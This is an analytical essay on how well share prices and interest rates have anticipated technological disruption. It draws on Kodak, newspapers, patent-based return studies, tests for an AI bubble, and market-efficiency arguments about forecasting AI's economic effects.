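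Kodak's profits held up for a while, reaching $1.4 billion in 2000, which Oninvest's *Kodak moment* describes as the best result in its history. In 2002 its shares outperformed all others in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and *Eastman Kodak Files for Bankruptcy* (Elfenbein, 2012) notes that its shares had lagged the market for almost all of the previous 40 years, except in the early 1980s and mid-1990s. If investors had priced in the end of film early and accurately, the shares would have fallen and then roughly kept pace with the market. The long lag looks more as if investors were repeatedly disappointed, though competition from Fuji caused part of it.

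### When investors' opinions change the outcome

Investors can also influence whether an incumbent survives. Benner (2007), in *The incumbent discount*, argued that a company's share price falls when new technology forces it out of the category investors are used to placing it in. A photographic film company that turns into an electronics company may lose its old shareholders before it attracts new ones. Its managers may then decide to change the company more slowly.

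Benner and Ranganathan (2011), in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, tested part of this idea on photography, telephone and newspaper companies from 2000 to 2007, with food companies for comparison. Companies facing a new technology tended to cut capital spending the year after analysts' recommendations became more negative, and this link was stronger than at other firms. Companies that kept investing despite poor ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which usually raise the share price.

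Analysts may have noticed trouble that would have forced the companies to cut spending anyway. But if the effect is real, a low share price can help cause the decline it seems to predict. A high share price can also do harm if it rewards managers for concentrating on the old business.

### Newspapers and three older industries

Newspaper investors also seem to have reacted late. The asset manager Ninety One calculated the returns of four old industries while a new technology spread. It split each period roughly when the technology had reached half its users or, for railways, half the final network. The table shows average yearly returns, including dividends.

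| Old industry and new technology | Early period | Old industry | Market | Late period | Old industry | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals and railways, UK | 1830–60 | 3% | 5% | 1860–90 | 4% | 6% |
| Railways and cars, US | 1911–25 | 6% | 9% | 1925–39 | −4% | 4% |
| Cinema and television, US | 1945–55 | 6% | 16% | 1955–65 | 11% | 11% |
| Publishing and the internet, US | 1993–2003 | 12% | 11% | 2003–18 | −1% | 8% |

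More than half of American households had internet access by the end of 2002, yet publishing shares had slightly beaten the market over the previous decade. Investors had also raised the price they paid relative to publishers' financial results by 5% a year, the same rate as for the market as a whole, so they were treating publishing like any other industry. Newspapers' advertising revenue peaked at nearly $50 billion in 2005 and then collapsed. A dollar invested in publishing in 2003 had become about 86 cents by 2018, compared with about $3.17 for a dollar invested in the market. The publishing group probably includes companies other than newspapers, so newspaper owners may have done even worse.

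Cinema is the best example of investors anticipating disruption. Between 1945 and the early 1960s, yearly admissions in the United States fell from over four billion to around one billion. Cinema shares did much worse than the market in the first decade but matched it in the second, although the business was still shrinking. This means investors had marked the shares down by about the right amount by 1955.

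The canal companies' total market value fell by more than half between 1830 and 1860, but their shareholders still earned 3% a year because the companies kept paying dividends. Shareholders in a declining software company might have less protection. Ninety One puts the software sector's dividend yield at only 0.7%, and many software companies spend heavily on buybacks to offset the new shares they give employees.

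Ford was another unlisted winner. It had as much as 60% of the American car market in the early 1920s but did not list until 1956. General Motors returned 29% a year between 1911 and 1939, while the other listed car makers returned 9%, so an investor who was right about cars could still have missed most of the gains.

### How fair prices can look like a bubble

Shares in firms that introduce a new technology often soar and then crash. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed that this pattern can arise even when investors are rational, although many people take it as proof of irrationality.

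Their model begins with a large old economy that earns an average of about 12% a year on its capital. Someone invents a new technology, which would change that average by an unknown amount *ψ*. At first people's best guess for *ψ* is zero, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, so the technology is as likely to be worse than the old one as better. It would be foolish to convert the whole economy at once. Instead, a few small firms try out the technology, and everyone learns from their results:

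$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_t^2}=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_0^2}+\left(\frac{\phi}{\sigma_N}\right)^2t$$

Here *σ̂*ₜ is the remaining uncertainty about *ψ* after *t* years, *φ* is how quickly productivity returns to its average after a shock, and *σ*_N is the size of the random shocks that affect only the new firms. Learning is slow because these shocks make *ψ* hard to estimate. With the paper's main parameter values, eight years of experience reduce the uncertainty only from 4 points to about 3.5.

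After eight years the economy adopts the technology if the best estimate of *ψ*, written *ψ̂*, is high enough:

$$\hat\psi\ \ge\ \frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{A}+\frac{(\gamma-1)A\hat\sigma^2}{2}$$

*κ* is the fraction of capital lost in the conversion (10%), *γ* measures people's dislike of risk (4), and *A* is roughly the number of years the full effect on the economy will last (about 18). The required gain is about 3.9 points a year. Conversion costs account for only 0.6 points, and the other 3.3 compensate people for the risk that the estimate is wrong.

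Shares in the small new firms start out expensive, partly because uncertainty about growth raises their value. An investment of $100 that grows 12% a year for 20 years becomes $965. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 8% or 16%, the average result is higher, at $1,206, because the gain from faster growth is larger than the loss from slower growth. This risk matters little to investors at this stage, since the new firms are a tiny part of their wealth.

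If the firms do well, investors expect more cash from them, which raises their share prices. But the whole economy also becomes more likely to adopt the technology, so a mistake about it could hurt everyone at the same time. Investors cannot diversify away that risk, so they require a higher return, which lowers share prices. Prices rise early on, when the increase in expected cash has the larger effect, and fall as adoption approaches and the higher required return outweighs it.

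With the paper's parameter values, the second effect makes the new firms worth about 80% less if *ψ̂* ends just above the threshold than if it ends just below, although expected productivity is almost the same. The old economy's shares also fall as adoption becomes more likely, because the discount rate rises and firms face the cost of converting. A new technology can therefore lower incumbents' share prices even if those firms will eventually use it profitably.

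Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories. The new technology was adopted in only about 2% of them, and in those the new firms' shares typically rose and then crashed. Across all 50,000, investors earned on average the return they required. Investors in the model could not have profited by selling at the top, because they didn't know beforehand that their history would be one of the few with a revolution.

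### Railways in the 1850s and the internet in the 1990s

If this explanation is right, the new firms' beta (how much their shares move when other shares move 1%) should rise sharply just before the economy adopts the technology. Pástor and Veronesi looked for this rise in American railway shares and in the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies.

| | Railways | Internet |
|---|---|---|
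| Beta of new-technology shares | From about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Their price | Down 58% from June 1853 to October 1857 | Quadrupled from 1996 to March 2000, then lost the whole gain by October 2002 |
| Price of other shares | Down 34% from June 1853 to October 1857 | A much smaller rise and fall |
| Productivity afterwards | Farm output per worker grew unusually fast in the 1860s | Yearly growth rose from 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005 |

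The internet figures match the model well, but the test is partly circular. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the economy had adopted the internet by 2002 largely because prices, beta and productivity behaved then as the model predicts at adoption. There is more independent evidence for the adoption of railways. The length of track more than tripled during the 1850s, and the first railway bridge across the Mississippi opened in 1856.

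However, the railway share price data are poor. Each beta comes from only 36 monthly returns, and no month before 1848 has more than five railway shares with a usable return. Several banks also failed in October 1857, which could have frightened investors whatever they thought of railways.

### The case for mispricing

Economists including Robert Shiller and Carlota Perez attribute such booms and crashes to irrational investors. The huge sums spent on the internet in the 1990s support their view. Companies laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused in 2009. Pástor and Veronesi admit that their model cannot explain this spending, because it assumes that people risk almost no money on a technology until they have learned about it. They accept that irrationality may have contributed to both the overinvestment and the share prices.

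Their main reply is that theories of irrational investors do not usually predict a rise in beta. That is fair, but a panic can also raise beta by making shares of all kinds fall together, with the most speculative falling furthest. The model also explains little about the many internet companies that went bankrupt. Their shareholders lost everything because the companies never generated the cash investors had expected, whereas in the model prices crash just as the technology succeeds.

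Forecasts from the time show how easily people could be right about the internet but wrong about share prices over the next few years. Greenwood and Jovanovic wrote in 1999 that the stock market, if read as a forecast, implied faster growth in profits and productivity. In June 2000, three months after the Nasdaq's peak, Jovanovic expected the prosperity to last until the next big technology arrived. Productivity growth did speed up, but by October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost about three-quarters of its peak value. Patient investors eventually did well, since internet shares returned 12% a year from 1993 to 2018 by Ninety One's calculation, compared with 9% for the market.

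### Choosing cases with hindsight

Computers, digital cameras, railways, cars, television and the internet all succeeded, and studying only successes makes investors look slow even if they judged the odds correctly. If investors rightly give each threatened industry a 20% chance of destruction, a historian who studies only the industries that were destroyed will find that investors missed four-fifths of the loss every time.

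This could explain much of publishing's record. By 2018, publishing shareholders had 73% less than if they had owned the whole market since 2003. If investors in 2003 had given that outcome a 20% chance, the price would have been fair if publishing shares beat the market by a modest 1.1% or so a year in all other cases. If they had thought the outcome 90% likely, the shares would have had to end up worth more than seven times as much as the market in the remaining cases. The returns show that investors did not regard the collapse as nearly certain, but they do not show that investors should have done so.

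Hindsight can also make investors look wiser than they were. A researcher who knows that computers transformed the economy can search earlier decades for a fall in share prices and credit investors with foresight. Such a search usually finds a fall, but the fall usually has several possible causes.

To judge investors fairly, researchers need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. Famous cases are chosen with hindsight. Kodak's bankruptcy is well known, for example, but few people cite the newspapers that survived the arrival of television in the 1950s. Pástor and Veronesi do mention a technology that failed, the airship, which never became a major form of transport. Large-sample tests come closer to the list researchers need than any collection of famous cases.

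## Tests of market foresight across many technologies

Patents allow a fairer test of market foresight than famous cases do, because patent offices publish inventions before anyone knows whether they will succeed, so the records include failures. Economists have used millions of patents to test how quickly investors recognise the value of new technology. Most of these studies measure gains to the firms that invent or adopt it. Much less work examines losses to incumbents, the kind investors feared for software companies in 2026.

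### Reactions to a single patent

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) measured how American companies' share prices moved when the companies received patents. The sample contains about 1.8 million patents granted between 1926 and 2010. The patent office grants patents on Tuesdays, so the researchers took each firm's return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the market's return.

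In November 2001 Amazon received a patent on using customers' electronic shopping carts to recommend other products, and its shares rose 34% in two days. But most reactions to patent grants are too small to detect in a single case. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has applied for a patent worth $10 million, and investors give the application a 56% chance of success, roughly the average. The share price already includes $5.6 million for the patent, so the grant adds only $4.4 million, or 0.44%. The three-day returns in the sample have a standard deviation of 3.9%, about nine times as much. Kogan and colleagues estimate that news about patents accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance of these returns.

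To estimate patent values from such noisy share prices, the researchers assume that no patent is worth less than zero. A patent therefore receives a positive estimate even if the firm's shares fall 10% that week. The estimates are still informative, because patents with higher estimated values later received more citations from other patents. A firm grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over five years if its own innovation was one standard deviation higher, and 2.7% to 5.1% less if its rivals' innovation was one standard deviation higher and it did not innovate itself.

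Investors therefore seem to recognise at least part of a patent's value within days. The study cannot show whether they recognise all of it, because its method treats the price reaction as correct. If investors always noticed only half of a patent's value at first, every estimate would be half as large, but the more valuable patents would still receive more citations. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* also finds that the errors in these estimates are negatively correlated with the patents' true values, as we would expect if the method overvalues weak patents and undervalues the strong ones, which matter most for disruption.

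### Industries whose patents move in the same direction

A single patent rarely changes an industry, so Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2026), in *New Technology Sectoral Disruptions*, looked for periods when several related industries began to patent similar things at the same time, as in the internet boom of the late 1990s. They gave every industry with enough patents a disruption score each month, rather than choosing technologies by hand. Their tests of share returns cover 1951 to 2020.

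The score uses the text of the patents. A machine learning model turns each patent into a point in a space with 64 dimensions, placing patents on similar subjects close together. The average point of an industry's patents in a given month is that industry's position. For two industries, *j* and *k*, the researchers calculate

$$D_{jk}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{m=1}^{12}\cos(P_{j,m},P_{k,m})-\cos(\bar P_j,\bar P_k)$$

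*P*ⱼ,ₘ is the position of industry *j* in month *m*, and *P̄*ⱼ is its position over the whole year. Cosine similarity (cos) is higher when two positions lie in similar directions. The formula averages the two industries' similarity in each month and subtracts their similarity over the whole year, so it works like a covariance. Two industries that both turn to sensors in spring and batteries in autumn get a higher result than two that make the same changes at different times. Industries that have always patented similar things do not get a high result for that reason alone.

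An industry's score is the sum of its results with its three most similar industries, each weighted by that industry's share of total stock market value. Caskurlu and colleagues also calculated a version for 1988 onwards that groups firms by how they describe their products in annual reports rather than by official industry codes.

One check of the score used 37 patents from an existing list of breakthroughs. Scores in the surrounding industries were roughly flat for the five years before each breakthrough, then rose and peaked in the third year afterwards. After large disruptions, the affected firms' products also became more alike.

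These checks are encouraging, but weighting by market value means that share prices can affect a score that is supposed to measure technology. With the official industry codes, even the highest scores round to zero and the rest are negative. Multiplying a negative number by a small market share brings it closer to zero, so an industry can score high because its neighbours are worth little, even if their patents have not converged.

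### How late investors were

The table shows the extra abnormal return, in percent a month, of firms whose disruption score was one standard deviation higher. Month 0 is the first month when enough patents had been published to calculate the score. Small firms are those with below-median assets. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Month of the return | Small firms, grouped by product, 1988–2020 | Large firms, grouped by product, 1988–2020 | Small firms, official industries, 1951–2020 | Large firms, official industries, 1951–2020 |
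|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before | 0.01 | **0.20** | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 months before | 0.09 | **0.13** | **0.11** | 0.02 |
| Month 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | **0.11** | 0.05 |
| 2 months after | **0.13** | **0.15** | **0.12** | **0.09** |
| 6 months after | **0.17** | **0.16** | **0.15** | **0.10** |
| 12 months after | **0.13** | **0.17** | **0.23** | **0.11** |
| 18 months after | **0.25** | **0.17** | **0.21** | **0.12** |
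| 24 months after | **0.21** | **0.13** | **0.16** | 0.08 |
| 36 months after | **0.18** | **0.13** | **0.15** | 0.09 |

Small firms gained most between one and two and a half years after the disruption became measurable. Caskurlu and colleagues calculate that a score one standard deviation above average raised a small firm's return by about 2.6% a year, or 5% over two years. Large disruptions, with scores two or three standard deviations above average, would raise the two-year return by 10% to 15%. Large firms gained less in the longer sample, and the difference was clearest between 10 and 18 months after measurement. When the researchers grouped firms by product, the gap between small and large firms was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

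Caskurlu and colleagues conclude that investors did not anticipate these disruptions at all, but the table contains two exceptions. Large firms grouped by product did well a year before the score was measurable, and small firms in the longer sample did well from about eight months before. Some investors may have noticed the technology before the patents came out. Rising share prices may also have encouraged firms to follow their neighbours into a fashionable field, in which case the returns helped to cause the disruption.

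Company insiders were late too, though this evidence is weaker. Executives and directors of firms with high scores sold more shares on balance than insiders at other firms. When firms were grouped by product, this extra selling did not shrink significantly until a year after month 0, and it kept shrinking through about month 32. When firms were grouped by official industry codes, the change was not significant. Insiders also sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as buying a house.

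The evidence from analysts is more useful because a change in the return that investors require cannot explain errors in earnings forecasts. Compared with the year before measurement, analysts' earnings forecasts for firms with high scores became significantly too low after nine months in one version of the test and after 15 months in the other.

### Could anyone have used the score?

The patents were public in month 0, but no investor in 1965 could have calculated the score, which takes nearly 100 gigabytes of data and a language model. The delay shows that prices did not reflect everything in the published patents, but not that investors ignored anything they could reasonably have known. A large fund could easily calculate such a score in 2026.

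The language model could also have brought hindsight into the test, since Google trained it on patents from the whole period. To rule this out, Caskurlu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler model, trained at each date only on patents that already existed. The results were similar. The gains also remained when they excluded the technology boom of the 1990s.

Trading costs would reduce the profits but probably not eliminate them, because scores change slowly and an investor could hold the same shares for a long time. Still, small firms' shares are expensive to trade, and a return of 2.6% a year is a small margin for covering those costs.

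The joint hypothesis problem affects the results for large firms most. The table uses a model with five influences on returns. With firms grouped by product, the large firms' gain 18 months after measurement fell from 0.17% a month to 0.06% under a rival model and was no longer significant. The small firms' gain fell from 0.25% to 0.19% and remained significant. Whether investors were slow to value the large firms' gains therefore depends on which theory of risk we believe.

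Even for small firms, some of the extra return could be a reward for risk. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors require a higher return from innovative firms as the whole economy gets closer to adopting their technology. But analysts' low forecasts suggest that at least part of the return came from unexpected good news.

This study is good evidence that investors were slow to recognise winners' gains, but it does not show that they missed disrupted incumbents' losses. Large firms cut research and grew more slowly after a disruption, and in the longer sample their market value relative to their assets fell by about 7%. Caskurlu and colleagues compare them with the cable company Comcast, which struggled to respond to streaming while the initially smaller Netflix adapted well. Yet the large firms' shares did not earn negative abnormal returns. A company's market value can fall relative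 to its assets without a loss to shareholders, for instance if it pays out more cash.

### Slow news between companies with similar technology

A simpler test is whether good news about one company's technology reaches the share prices of others that use similar technology. *Technological links and predictable returns* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that it does, but with a delay. When companies with similar technology did well in one month, a company's own shares tended to do well in the next. The pattern was stronger for companies that investors paid less attention to. Buying shares in the companies whose technological peers had done best, and selling short those whose peers had done worst, earned an abnormal return of 1.17% a month.

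That figure gives tiny companies as much weight as large ones. Weighted by market value, the return was 0.69% a month, according to Alpha Architect (2019). Qiu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Technology and return predictability*, found a similar pattern, worth about 1.05% a month. Their result makes a simple calculation error less likely, though both teams probably used many of the same shares and years.

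Trading costs are a much bigger problem because the strategy changes its holdings every month. Suppose it replaces 80% of the shares on both sides each month, and each trade costs 0.25%. Each replacement takes two trades, a sale and a purchase, so the monthly cost is 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.25%, or 0.8%. A gain of 1.17% would shrink to 0.37%, and a gain of 0.69% would become a loss. At 0.1% per trade, which is more realistic for large companies, the 0.69% gain would shrink to 0.37%. Lee and colleagues found the strongest effect in shares that were difficult to trade against, so these costs may be the main reason the pattern survived.

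The pattern also applies to bad news, since a company tended to do badly after its neighbours did. This shows only that news can take a month or more to spread. It does not test whether investors foresee disruption, because a company and its neighbours may all suffer from the same technology.

Investors also seem to misjudge research spending. In 2013 the economists Lauren Cohen, Karl Diether and Christopher Malloy reported that some firms consistently get more sales growth from their research than others, and that share prices did not fully reflect this. If two firms each spend $100 million on research, but one has usually earned three times as much from it, investors who value the spending equally will pay too little for that firm's shares and too much for the other's. Investors could tell such firms apart using old accounts, so the test did not depend on knowing which inventions would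 succeed.

### AI patents

Investors were slow to value AI patents for most of the past three decades, though this may have changed. *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues, 2023) found that share prices barely moved in the week after a company received an AI patent. The shares then returned about 5% a year more than expected for roughly three years, or about 16% in total.

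Higher risk seems unlikely to explain the higher returns. Companies that produced more AI inventions became less risky, with steadier profits and share prices, so investors should have required a lower return from them. Their profits rose only briefly. The most natural explanation is that investors took years to recognise the benefit of lower risk, which is harder to see than a jump in earnings.

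In the last five years of the data, the slow rise in share prices after AI patents was no longer statistically significant. Investors may have learned to pay attention to AI, or traders may have discovered the pattern and removed it by trading on it. The change could also be chance, since five years of share returns are too few to rule out a small remaining effect.

This fading is the only direct evidence here on whether such patterns last once people know about them. Lee and colleagues' data end in 2012, seven years before they published, and Caskurlu and colleagues' return data end in 2020, so neither study can show what happened after investors had read it. Patterns that existed before anyone had described them are a poor guide to how quickly professional investors react to AI now.

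### Losses at firms with ageing technology

The best evidence on incumbents' losses comes from Ma's *Technological Obsolescence*, which measures how quickly other inventors abandon the ideas that a company's own inventions relied on. Suppose a firm's patents cite 350 earlier patents by others. If other inventors cited those 350 patents 1,000 times in 2003 and 900 times in 2005, the firm's technology became 10% more obsolete by this measure. The firm's own citations are excluded, so a badly managed firm does not look more obsolete just because it patents less.

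The measure predicts slower growth. In the same industry and year, a firm whose obsolescence was one standard deviation higher had 2.9 percentage points less profit growth over the next five years and 1.8 points less employment growth. The effect was larger when the ageing ideas were central to the firm's products, so an old engine design would hurt a car maker more than an old radio design.

Investors did not fully anticipate this decline. Ma sorted firms each June from 1986 to 2016 by their obsolescence in the previous calendar year. Over the next 12 months, the 30% with the freshest technology beat the 30% with the most obsolete by an average of 3.7% a year. Analysts' earnings forecasts for the obsolete firms were also too optimistic. As in the study by Caskurlu and colleagues, this makes it harder to attribute the whole difference in returns to risk.

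The estimated size of the mistake depends on the model of required returns. After adjusting for risk, Ma estimates a gap of 4.4% to 7.3% a year, as much as twice the unadjusted figure. Obsolete firms tend to have low share prices relative to the value of their assets. Standard models predict above-average returns for such shares, so a mediocre return falls well short of the prediction.

Part of the gap comes from good returns at firms with fresh technology. Compared with other patenting firms, Ma found that the fresh group earned 0.27% a month more and the obsolete group 0.17% less. The second figure, which is the relevant one for incumbents, comes to about 2% a year. If that shortfall lasted five years, the obsolete firms' shares were about 10% overpriced at the start. Investors had probably noticed only part of the decline.

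Trading costs are less likely to undermine this result, because the portfolios change only once a year and give large companies more weight than small ones. Ma also formed the portfolios using only data that were public at the time.

This study suggests that investors usually mark down threatened incumbents too little, but the finding may not apply to software in 2026. Ma attributes the mistake to obsolescence being slow, complicated and easy to overlook, whereas AI agents made headlines daily. Patents also miss an important kind of competition, because a company that builds its own replacement for a PDF tool has no need to patent it.

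### Demand that investors could foresee

Investors can also neglect the distant future when no new technology is involved. In 2007 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet studied changes in demand that can be predicted from the number of births. A baby boom, for example, means more customers for toys within a few years and more for beer about two decades later.

They found that forecast demand growth five to ten years ahead predicted which industries' shares would do well over the following year, but forecast growth over the next few years did not. Investors had apparently included the near future in share prices but given little thought to anything beyond about five years. Prices moved as the distant change came closer and investors noticed it.

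This result covers losses as well as gains, since a fall in births hurts toy makers. It also largely avoids the danger of choosing technologies with hindsight. But large baby booms are rare, so the evidence comes from a few population changes that affected many industries at once.

If investors had treated AI the same way, they would have ignored damage expected in the 2030s until it came closer. The fall in early 2026 looks different, because share prices dropped while forecasts of near-term earnings rose. Either investors had become more concerned about the distant future than DellaVigna and Pollet's results suggest, or they had other reasons to sell.

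### Mistakes or rewards for risk

*Pricing Technological Innovators* (Bena, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that how much of this slow adjustment counts as a mistake can easily change with the model used to judge returns. The study ranked firms by the number of patents they had received relative to their market value, with data going back to 1926. Under standard models, firms with many patents for their market value were still earning abnormal returns ten years after the ranking. By that measure, investors seem to have badly mispriced these firms, even with a decade to correct the error.

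But the abnormal returns disappeared when the researchers also controlled for a factor based on firms' expected growth. This would mean investors made no mistake if they really do require a higher return from firms with high expected growth. But the factor could itself reflect mispricing, and then controlling for it would only hide the mistake. Share returns alone cannot show which explanation is right.

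Analysts' earnings forecasts partly resolve this problem, since they were too low for the winners and too high for the obsolete firms, as slow learning would predict. Analysts are not the investors who set prices, and some have reasons to be optimistic about the companies they cover. But that optimism cannot easily explain why their forecasts for the winners were too low.

### Booms that end in crashes

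Prices can also move too far. In 2019 Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You examined industries whose share prices had risen sharply. According to Wang and Chen's summary in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), such rises predicted a higher probability of a crash but not necessarily lower average returns. Of 40 American industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and far outperformed the market, 21 then crashed, losing at least 40% of their value.

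Crashes can occur even when average returns are normal. If half of all booming industries lost 40% and the other half gained 60%, the average return would be 10%, and always selling after a boom would do no better than always holding on. Greenwood and colleagues chose industries only by how much their prices had risen, so their list includes booms that never crashed.

A fair price averages over good and bad outcomes, so a higher risk of a crash does not prove that the earlier price was irrational. But Greenwood and colleagues found that some features of booms, such as high volatility and many new share issues, helped predict which ones would end badly. That is harder to reconcile with an efficient market, although an investor using these signals would have had only a few dozen earlier booms to learn from.

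For AI, this result is most relevant to chip makers, whose shares had soared by October 2026. It has little relevance to software companies, whose shares had fallen sharply. A similar study of industries that had suddenly lost a third of their value would be more informative about software companies.

### Statistical tests for an AI bubble

Some tests look for a bubble in the path of the price itself. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, start from a model in which today's price depends on the previous one:

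$$x_t=\mu+\delta x_{t-1}+\text{recent changes}+u_t$$

Here *x*ₜ is the price, *μ* is a constant, and *u*ₜ is a random shock. When *δ* equals 1, shocks push the price up or down, but one rise does not tend to cause another. When *δ* is greater than 1, the price is explosive. With *δ* = 1.02 and no constant or shocks, a price of $100 rises by $2 in the next period and by slightly more in each period after that. The test dates the start of a bubble to the point when there is strong evidence that *δ* exceeds 1.

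Large random shocks can look like explosive growth. Older versions of the test detected too many bubbles because they assumed that the typical size of shocks stays the same, which is a bad assumption for AI shares. Sarkar and Wells allow the typical size to change over time. Among 12 technology and chip companies, they found especially strong signs of a bubble in the recent prices of Alphabet and the chip maker TSMC. They also identified earlier episodes at Tesla, from June 2020 to March 2021, and at Nvidia, from January to August 2024.

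The choice of companies makes these findings less surprising. Sarkar and Wells selected the 12 partly for their high market value in March 2026, which favours companies whose shares had already risen enormously. The test also ignores cash flows, so an explosive price can reflect either excessive optimism or equally explosive growth in profits. Wang and Chen note that Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter, so at least part of the rise in its share price had a basis in sales.

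The test would not necessarily have helped investors either. It dates the start of the Nasdaq bubble of the 1990s to April 1995 and its collapse to September 2000, six months after the index peaked. An investor who sold at the start of the bubble would have avoided the crash but also missed the rise before it, and so gained little or nothing overall.

Wang and Chen propose combining price tests with estimates of what companies are worth. They measure excess as the gap between the price and the estimated value. They acknowledge that this measure is subject to the joint hypothesis problem, because an analyst who assumes too high a discount rate will conclude that fairly priced shares are too expensive.

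They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market, such as among AI application companies that make little profit. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement based on mixed evidence, and they present their full set of tests as a design for future work. All these methods also test for overpricing, so none can show whether investors were paying too little for established software companies in April 2026.

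## Whether market efficiency makes prices a good forecast of AI

Some people argue that nobody should expect more or less from AI than investors do. The argument has four steps:

1. Investors who know better than others how AI will develop can profit from that knowledge.
2. To profit they have to trade, and their trades move prices towards what they know.
3. Prices therefore contain the best forecast available.
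4. Everyone else should defer to that forecast.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used market prices in this way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. The paper argued in an appendix that if investors expected AGI soon, interest rates would be high, AI shares would be expensive, and shares in companies that AI could replace would be cheap. Both share-price patterns appeared during 2026. But investors would price shares much the same way if they thought AI was merely a very profitable product, so interest rates are the better test.

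Share prices have sometimes reflected facts that nobody had announced. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who made the best-known version of the argument in January 2023, give two examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before any definitive information was public. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, and the economist Armen Alchian worked out from this that the bombs contained lithium. In both cases, though, some people were already in a position to know the answer, whereas nobody yet knows what AI agents will be able to do in 2036.

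### The cost of information

Prices cannot reflect all available information, because if they did, nobody would pay to gather it. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how much information prices should leave out.

In their model, investors can pay *c* for information *θ* about an asset's future value *u*, or they can learn what they can from the price *P*. The price is an imperfect guide because some trading has nothing to do with information. Investors keep buying information until paying for it is no better than relying on the price, which happens when

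$$\operatorname{Var}(u\mid P)=e^{2ac}\,\operatorname{Var}(u\mid\theta)$$

The left side is the uncertainty, measured as variance, that remains for someone who sees only the price. Var(*u* | *θ*) is the variance that remains for someone who paid for the information, and *a* measures investors' dislike of risk. If *ac* is 0.05, someone who sees only the price is left with about 10% more variance than someone who paid.

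The gap between public information about AI and what share prices reflect is probably small, because a fund that manages billions of dollars can easily afford to test new models and hire people who understand them. It is harder for investors to learn what unreleased models can do. Developers know, but their staff may not be free to trade on that knowledge.

A bigger problem is that Var(*u* | *θ*) may be very large, in which case even an efficient price can be a bad forecast. This is a reason not to be confident in the market's forecast even if we defer to it, though it doesn't justify preferring someone else's.

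### How a correct bet can lose money

Investors who know that a price is wrong may still be unable to correct it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1997 that professional traders mostly use other people's money, and that their clients tend to withdraw it after losses.

Suppose a fund with $100 million believes that AI will raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) from 1.6% to 4.6%. Bond prices fall when rates rise, so the fund borrows and sells $200 million of inflation-protected bonds, each with a single payment due in 20 years. If rates rose to 4.6% immediately, the bonds would lose 44% of their value and the fund would gain about $88 million.

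But suppose rates first fall to 0.6%. The bonds gain 22%, which leaves the fund with $56 million, and its clients withdraw half of that. To keep its bet at twice its capital, the fund has to buy back about $187 million of bonds just when it thinks they are most overpriced. This buying pushes the price further from the level the fund believes is right. If rates then rise to 4.6%, the smaller bet gains only about $30 million. The clients end up with $87 million, including what they withdrew, so they lose 13% even though the fund's forecast was correct.

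Long horizons make such bets even less attractive. If a share costs 30% more than it is worth and the price corrects within a year, a short seller gains 23%. If the correction takes 20 years, the gain is about 1.3% a year before the cost of borrowing the share. Mistakes about AI's effects in the 2030s could therefore last much longer than mistakes about next quarter's sales.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge these risks but doubt that investors would ignore such a large opportunity. They estimate that if long-term rates are three percentage points too low, a correction would cost holders of US government bonds alone at least $1 trillion. Traders could not simply collect that sum as profit, because their own selling would move the price. Still, some foundations and wealthy individuals can wait decades without worrying about clients, so limits to arbitrage explain moderate pricing errors better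 than gigantic ones.

### No security pays if AI transforms the economy

Investors cannot buy a liquid security that pays out if AI transforms the economy. They have to trade shares and bonds, whose prices also depend on taxes, wars, competition and much else. Chow and colleagues propose new securities linked to long-term economic growth, which would be a more direct, though still imperfect, way to bet on that outcome.

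Even the price of a contract that paid out directly on the outcome would be hard to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $100 in ten years if the economy is growing 30% a year by then, and investors think this has a 50% chance. People in such an economy might be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to them as in an ordinary one. The contract would then cost only 9% as much as a bond that is certain to pay $100, and someone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that investors gave the boom a 9% chance.

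Prices are an even worse guide to the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Chow and colleagues point out that people who expect extinction can borrow money and spend it now, which works even if other investors never change their minds. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's interest rate.

### What interest rates should do

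Chow and colleagues chose real interest rates because a wonderful future and a terrible one should both raise them. Shares are more ambiguous, since a catastrophe would make them worthless while a boom could raise or lower their prices. The simplest formula for the real rate is

$$r=\rho+\sigma g$$

*r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, partly because they might die first. *σ* is how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. If people expect to be far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

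The risk of extinction works through *ρ*, since saving is pointless for people who will not be there to spend the money. If *s* is the yearly chance of survival, the formula becomes

$$1+r=\frac{(1+\rho)(1+g)^\sigma}{s}$$

With 2% growth, a 2% yearly risk of extinction raises the real rate from 3.0% to 5.1%.

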